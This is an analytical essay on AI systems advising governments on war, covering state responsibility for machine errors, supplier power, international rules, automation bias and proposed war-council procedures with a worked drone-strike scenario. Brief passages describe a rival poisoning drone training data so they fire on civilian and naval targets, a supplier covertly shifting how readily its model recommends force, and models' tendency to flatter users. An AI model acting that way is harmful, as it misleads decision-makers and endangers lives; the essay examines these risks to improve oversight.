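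The satellite photographs are a worrying precedent. Judges could at least compare them with the graves that investigators dug up, but there is no physical evidence to check a forecast of an enemy's intentions against. An inquiry that trusted such a forecast because it came from a respected agency would repeat the mistake of 2002. Logan sees this danger too, and points out that an AI company could invoke trade secrets much as the United States invoked national security.

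She also overstates the shortage of documents, since a government can choose to keep prompts, answers and search logs. These won't show why the model gave a particular answer, but Chilcot's most important findings came from comparing what advisers wrote with what ministers said and did, which didn't require knowing what anyone was thinking.

### When a machine starts a war by mistake

Deeks asks instead when a state has broken international law because its machine made an error. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that fires at an attacker who doesn't exist has broken the law, however careful it was. But after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it acted on a mistake about the facts, and several other countries, including Britain, seemed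 to agree.

Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. An honest and reasonable mistake might then not be unlawful, although the state might still have to pay for the damage. She tests this standard on three imaginary accidents with armed underwater drones:

- **A flawed system.** A state's drones mistake two foreign warships, which are passing lawfully through its waters, for an imminent attack and sink them. The state would have to show that it had trained and tested the drones reasonably.
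- **A poisoned system.** A rival corrupts the data that trained the drones, and they fire at a third country's cruise ship and naval headquarters. If the rival did this before the final tests, the drones' owner is probably responsible, because reasonable tests would have found the problem. If the rival hacked the drones after the tests, the owner has a better defence.
- **Two competing systems.** One state's drones use sonar to examine another's. The second state's drones jam the sonar, the first state's drones fire warning shots, and the second state's drones sink them. Deeks thinks both states acted unreasonably, because by now they should expect such encounters.

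She would like states to go further by having experts try to hack a system, testing it against an opposing one, and requiring very high confidence in its performance. That last requirement is demanding. To be 95% confident that a system wrongly fires in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, a state would need about 30,000 realistic test encounters without a single error:

0.9999^30,000 = 5%

Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of encounters that the testers had thought of.

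The standard suits automated self-defence, where a machine has seconds to act. Deeks suggests that the result would presumably be the same if an AI adviser had led a government into the mistake. That seems too generous, because the legal argument for excusing mistakes is strongest when a state has no time to deliberate, and a war council with weeks can check the advice. The defence would not have been available in the Iraq case, because Britain based its legal argument on Security Council resolutions, not self-defence.

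Her test also covers only whether a state is responsible, so it doesn't help parliament decide which minister should resign. Her advice on reviews is more useful here. She wants governments to commit to open and careful reviews of AI errors in the field, modelled on those that armed forces carry out after killing civilians.

### Companies that nobody elected

A government may be unable to explain its decision because a foreign company controls the AI system used to make it. *Architectures of AI* (Hammond-Errey, 2026) argues that American technology companies can now coerce, influence or reward smaller states as they decide whether to use force. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have an estimated 70% of the world market for cloud computing. Australia is paying Amazon to build the data centres that will hold its top-secret military and intelligence files.

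Her examples show that companies can affect how a state fights. Ukraine's forces have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had interruptions at key moments. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account in May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft has said it never suspended its services to the court itself.

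None of these cases shows a company steering a government into or out of a war. Smaller states have also long depended on larger allies for satellite intelligence and ammunition, which gives those allies similar influence. But an allied government, unlike a company, has to answer to its own voters. A company could also influence a decision without threatening anyone, for example by changing how readily its model recommends force, and the government using the model might not notice.

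The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether an AI supplier or a large state customer sets the limits. When Anthropic would not drop its restrictions, the Pentagon moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked the move on 26 March 2026, as Bechrakis reports in *Code of War*. Few other governments could put so much pressure on an American supplier.

Contracts between governments and companies settle what military AI may do, and the public has no formal part in the process. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, calls this "governance by procurement". In the Anthropic dispute, a company and a ministry negotiated the limits on a system that helps plan wars. Before the next war, legislators could ask to see such contracts, in secret if necessary.

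### The rules so far

Governments have agreed most readily on nuclear weapons, where they promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve any action before it happens. The table, based on Erskine and Miller's survey, lists the main international texts up to 2024, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | Who supported it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for nuclear weapon states, 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | Human control of nuclear decisions |
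| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | 51 countries by that November | Mainly weapons and the law on how states fight |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 countries | Military AI in general, including the risks of miscalculation and escalation |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The United States and China | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
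| UN resolution 79/239, December 2024 | The General Assembly | A request for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons |

The Blueprint goes furthest towards covering advice. It calls for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, so it applies to the briefing as well as the order. But a person could meet this requirement by reading an AI assessment and passing it on. The Blueprint also mentions the UN Charter, whereas the 2023 declaration refers to the law on how states fight.

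The UN secretary-general published governments' views on military AI in June 2025. Later that year the General Assembly called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. It also adopted a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, though the United States and Russia opposed it. Support for voluntary rules has weakened. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed a new declaration on military AI, and the United States and China did not.

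Hardly any of these rules apply to a model that advises a government on a conventional war. Erskine and Miller offer several explanations. Negotiators think of harm as something weapons do, and a program that writes memos doesn't look like a weapon. Civilians use the same models for ordinary work. War councils meet in secret, and governments dislike outside limits on how they decide to fight. Many officials still think of AI advice on war as a speculative prospect. Domestic and regional laws leave much the same gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

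These obstacles make a treaty on AI advice unlikely, and inspectors could hardly verify compliance with one. But a government can keep its own records without anyone else's agreement, and it loses no military advantage as long as it keeps them secure.

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy promises human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however the country uses AI. For other military uses, the Ministry of Defence issued a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. It sets ethical principles and requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry. Müller and colleagues see the directive as a promising early step, but report criticism that it is "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" and lacks meaningful human control.

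That criticism is fair if the aim is to ban certain uses, but for accountability, an inquiry mostly needs a good process. The more serious weakness is that JSP 936 applies only to the Ministry of Defence. The staff who drafted the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments on Iraq worked in the Cabinet Office, and Blair wrote his notes to Bush in Downing Street. Had they used AI, the directive would not have required them to keep their prompts.

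## How a council can use AI and still judge for itself

An AI system can give a war council forecasts, options and objections, but ministers still have to decide what the war is for, how many lives and how much risk that aim is worth, and when the evidence is good enough to act on. They also have to judge the opponent's intentions and accept responsibility for what follows.

Ministers hold the office, so they set the aim, decide how to value lives and bear responsibility for the choice. Even an AI that forecast perfectly would have no authority to decide that reopening a strait was worth 500 deaths. It could help ministers notice their assumptions, for example by calculating that a plan makes sense only if looking weak is as bad as losing a warship. Ministers remain responsible even when good records show how the AI reached its output. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes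 this traceability from accountability, because somebody still has to defend the choice.

People are often bad at reading an opponent, as Israeli analysts were in 1973 and 2023. If an AI system proves better at it, ministers should use it. But a prime minister can also telephone the other leader, make an offer and learn something from the reply that wasn't in anyone's files.

A council needs both skill and values to decide what evidence is enough, because the chance of success it requires depends on how bad it thinks failure would be. AI advice can stop people from asking whether they know enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always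 decline to answer.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 and cut correct answers from 28% to 10%. When the researchers paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people with AI declined more often, but only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

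Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions the model would fail, so their results don't show how accurate AI is in general. Ministers also have far more at stake than the study's ten cents. But a war council often asks about things that no training text contains, such as what an enemy leader told his generals last night.

### A person in the loop

Governments have promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Erskine and Miller accept that this is necessary but argue it is not enough. A leader may depend on AI for the data, the conclusions and the recommendation without being able to understand or check any of them. The leader's role could then "collapse into merely endorsing computer-generated outputs".

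Something like this may have happened in Catalonia, where officials use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials were careless, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high ones. But the screen doesn't show officials the 18% figure, and it gives them one button to confirm the rating and another to change it, so they never have to state a view of their own.

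Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", where analysts and planners work. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. A war council usually has more time than a soldier, but it too checks the advice at the end of the process, after the analysts and planners have done their work.

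Long before AI, ministers endorsed advice they could not check, as the British war cabinet did over the Belgrano. With AI, they also cannot question the source of a recommendation in the usual way. In Erskine's collection, the sociologist Jenny Davis therefore recommends "experts in the loop". She wants the core decision-makers to include senior officers and intelligence specialists with enough technical training to question the system, and thinks people with mainly technical skills would be inadequate for the role. Her proposal would help when an expert can recognise the machine's mistake, but it would have helped less in 1973, when the experts themselves held the mistaken belief.

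Erskine and Miller also doubt that there will be a single loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI systems. In a crisis, a president could receive several conflicting assessments, or one bland compromise between them. Erskine and Miller treat this as an added difficulty. Conflicting assessments are confusing, but a president who receives them can at least see that the answer is uncertain.

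### Does AI weaken judgement or strengthen it?

*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) starts from the just war tradition, a long-running debate about when war is morally permissible. AI forecasting seems well suited to applying two of its standards. A government should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should avoid limited strikes that are likely to grow into a wider war.

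Renic objects that success in war has no universal scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A system that compares past wars may therefore count different things as success. In 2011 such a system would surely have predicted NATO's quick military victory in Libya, but the country then collapsed. Renic worries that leaders will get a good answer to "Can we win?" and forget to ask what winning would achieve.

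He wants leaders to develop a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited and that force can't right every injustice. He also warns of action bias, the tendency to prefer action to inaction, which makes goalkeepers dive for a penalty instead of standing still. A council that keeps receiving ranked options may find it harder to choose none of them.

The philosopher Karina Vold is more hopeful. In Erskine and Miller's summary, she argues that AI could help commanders by narrowing down and ranking the possible courses of action, making a complicated situation easier to picture, and reducing the effects of exhaustion and emotion. Software could, for example, remind a commander who has slept for three hours to ask about fuel.

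Renic's argument applies to the first of these uses, because a system can only rank options against a definition of success that somebody has given it. Vold could reply that Renic himself calls the human record dismal. Leaders have started hopeless wars out of fear, revenge and overconfidence without help from software. American officials in Vietnam were counting enemy dead to measure success decades before language models existed, so removing AI from a council's deliberations would not make them wise.

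Neither Renic nor Vold tested these claims on people deciding about war. Renic is more convincing on how ministers choose an aim, and Vold on the staff work that follows. Renic's point that morale, will and luck are hard to measure is a stronger objection to systems that count tanks and budgets than to language models, which can discuss a country's history if someone asks. Vold's proposals also have risks. In Erskine's collection, she warns that people who rely on such tools may lose skills, and that changing a tool can affect how its users think. A device that monitored a defence minister's fatigue would also interest foreign intelligence services.

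Erskine and Davis look at the state instead of the individual. They argue that states learn by examining past decisions and changing their procedures. After the Iraq Inquiry, for example, Britain's Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages officials to challenge plans. Erskine and Davis expect AI to weaken this kind of learning in four ways:

- It disrupts the existing chains of command and review.
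- It hides steps in the decision that nobody can later audit.
- It builds deference to machines into official procedure.
- It ties plans to the past, because its training data come from the past.

The third argument is the most worrying. Suppose an assessment system is right 200 times, so officials halve the time they allow for checking it, then abolish the checker's post. When the next assessment is wrong, nobody is left to notice. The argument about hidden steps is weaker if a government keeps the model and full records. The argument about the past also applies to generals, and a model can at least use a report that arrived this morning. There is no direct evidence yet for Erskine and Davis's prediction about institutions.

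### Writing down a view first

If ministers write down their own answers before they see the AI's, they can't simply adjust its answer up or down, and they find out whether they had a view of their own.

Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. A supposed AI system rated the defendants correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the rating, and half afterwards. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it first. Earlier studies of bail decisions and food choices found a similar benefit from judging before seeing the advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, still calls the evidence for using AI as a second opinion "preliminary",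 and none of these experiments involved ministers.

The step takes a few minutes, but it can make people stubborn. In a 1955 experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people who had committed themselves to a written judgement gave way to a group less often. Writing down a view can therefore make a minister resist good advice as well as bad. For this reason, ministers should write their first views privately, and the form should include "not enough evidence" as an answer.

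### Telling an AI to object

AI models tend to agree with their users, so a council can instruct a model to make the best case against whichever option the council favours. The instruction should apply equally whether that option is to attack or to hold back. Otherwise, the criticism would favour one policy.

Experiments on human groups give this some support. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups that used a devil's advocate, or a debate between two opposing plans, made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decisions more readily. That difference could be a problem for ministers who use these methods and must then defend a war together.

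President Kennedy's advisers used the debate method during the Cuban missile crisis. They split into groups, wrote separate papers for a blockade and an air strike, and then criticised each other's papers.

A devil's advocate works less well when everyone knows the disagreement is an act. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted more and better ideas than one playing the part. Official dissent can also make a council complacent. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in 1968 that Johnson's advisers had turned George Ball into their in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They invited him to speak from time to time, felt they had given the other side a hearing, and continued to escalate. A council may find it even easier to ignore an AI that objects on command.

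An AI that responds to ministers' first answers may be too persuasive. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested an AI that explained why its suggestion was better than the choice a person had just made. People usually follow wrong AI advice less often when they have decided for themselves first, but this kind of explanation seemed to remove that protection. The AI should therefore not see ministers' first answers or argue with each of them individually. It can send its objections to an official, who checks them and presents only those the facts support.

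### Separate briefings

If every minister reads the same briefing, one mistake can mislead the whole council. Suppose five ministers have to judge whether an enemy will back down. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- All five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

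The total is 68%. If all five follow one briefing that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. The table shows the cases in between, assuming each minister simply follows the briefing.

| Separate briefings | Ministers reading each | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 68% |

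A second briefing helps the council judge how much to trust the answer, though it doesn't improve the vote, because the larger group always wins. Two independent briefings agree 52% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 69% of the time. When they disagree, the council's decision is no more likely to be right than a coin toss, so it has good reason to look for more evidence.

The gain disappears if the briefings contain the same errors, so the teams need different analysts, different models and, as far as possible, different sources. Giving one minister several AI opinions is no substitute for separate teams. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested such panels of AI advisers on prediction tasks and treats the pressure to conform as their main drawback.

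Each separate team also has less time and material. If the split reduced each minister's accuracy from 60% to below about 55%, the majority would do worse than with a single good briefing. If a shared belief made each minister right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time.

Ministers also have to tell one another what they have read. Since the 1980s, psychologists have given members of a group different information and watched them discuss a decision. In these studies, groups spend most of their time on what everyone already knows. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 25 years of this research. When the best answer depended on information only some members had, groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Ministers should therefore form a first view from separate briefings and then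 exchange everything, starting with the facts only one of them has.

### Ranges instead of adjectives

Stating probabilities as numbers makes it harder for ministers to agree that something is "unlikely" while each means something different. In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how numbers affect national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating.

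A single figure can also look more certain than it is. Erskine warns that AI predictions may insert "unwarranted certainty and singularity" into judgements about whether a war is permissible, making the war seem more permissible than it is. A council should see the range of answers from repeated runs of the model, and a separate, probably wider range from people who know what the model leaves out. This takes longer to read than one number, and some ministers will still remember only the middle of the range.

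### Rehearsals and a challenger

People who have seen a system fail are more likely to check it. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its later advice more carefully, though they still made some mistakes. Ministers could train the same way, in an exercise where the AI gives one confident but false assessment and they don't know in advance which one it is.

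Erskine compiled the Australian National University's 2025 recommendations, which the university also submitted to the UN. They include several such exercises. Osonde Osoba recommends regular red-team exercises to find blind spots that AI has created. Renic suggests using virtual reality to vary the speed of a crisis and find the point at which people start approving without reasoning. He also wants governments to leave slack in the process so that ministers have time to deal with problems that are new to the software.

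Ministers rarely have time for rehearsals, and what they learn from one may no longer apply once the company replaces the model. The rehearsals should use invented crises, because the model's training data may include how real ones ended.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, wants governments to make such questioning routine before a crisis begins. In Erskine's collection, he recommends training analysts to understand AI. He also recommends giving Australia's net assessment staff, who compare the country's strengths with its rivals', a "challenge function" focused on AI-assisted intelligence. Someone would then have the job of disputing the output, which should reduce the social risk of speaking up that kept Arthur Schlesinger quiet before the Bay of Pigs.

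Appointing someone to challenge intelligence assessments has a mixed record. Israel's Military Intelligence set up a department after 1973 to argue against its own assessments, and the country was surprised again in 2023. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Team B said the CIA was underestimating the threat, but many of Team B's own estimates proved far too high. So a challenger can be ignored, or can be influential and wrong. It probably helps if the challenger reports directly to the prime minister, sees the raw intelligence and has to make predictions that others can score.

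### A ninety-minute meeting

Suppose an enemy is launching drones at a country's main port from bases in a neighbouring state that has stayed out of the war. The armed forces propose bombing the bases. The attack would cross a border that both sides have respected, and the neighbour might join the war. Five ministers meet to decide. They rehearsed with the AI system last month, separate teams have briefed them, and a challenger has spent the day looking for faults in the plan.

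| Minutes | What the council does | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Each minister privately writes down the aim, a preferred option and the chance that the neighbour joins the war | Evidence, from experiments with the public |
| 10–20 | The secretary reads out the answers without names | Argument: juniors need not follow the prime minister |
| 20–35 | Ministers report facts that only their own briefing contained | Evidence that groups neglect such facts; argument that this cures it |
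| 35–45 | Officials show the AI's estimates as a range and list its missing sources | Evidence for numbers; argument for the list |
| 45–60 | The challenger presents the best objections, including those an AI produced | Mixed evidence on human devil's advocates; argument for the AI's part |
| 60–70 | Ministers score the outcomes and calculate the break-even chance | Argument: the values are theirs to set |
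| 70–80 | Ministers write down their views again | Some evidence, from the bail experiments |
| 80–90 | The prime minister decides, gives reasons and says what would change the decision | Argument: someone must answer for it |

Four ministers first put the chance that the neighbour will join the war at 10%, 15%, 20% and 40%. The fifth writes "not enough evidence". The interior minister then reports that the neighbour's police arrested two drone crews yesterday, which was in no other briefing. Twenty runs of the AI system give estimates from 15% to 45%. Its list of missing sources shows that it had no report of the arrests and nothing from inside the neighbour's government.

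The challenger argues that the enemy could move the drones within a week, so bombing might widen the war without protecting the port for long. The ministers score stopping the drones at 20, bringing the neighbour into the war at −80 and holding back at −5. For simplicity, they assume that the bombing stops the drones unless the neighbour joins the war. If q is the chance that it does, bombing is worth:

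20(1 − q) − 80q = 20 − 100q

This is better than −5 only if q is below 25%, which falls inside the AI's range and between the ministers' estimates. The neighbour's response to a direct request might settle the question, but more runs of the model wouldn't.

In the second round, three ministers oppose bombing now and two support it. The prime minister postpones the attack for 48 hours, moves air defences to the port and privately asks the neighbour to close the bases. The minutes record that the defence minister disagreed and that the council will reopen the decision early if the neighbour refuses or a drone attack gets through the new defences.

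A council with only twenty minutes could keep the private first answers, the AI's range and the challenger's strongest objection. It would have to skip the scoring, but the prime minister should still say aloud how likely a wider war would have to be to make the attack not worth it.
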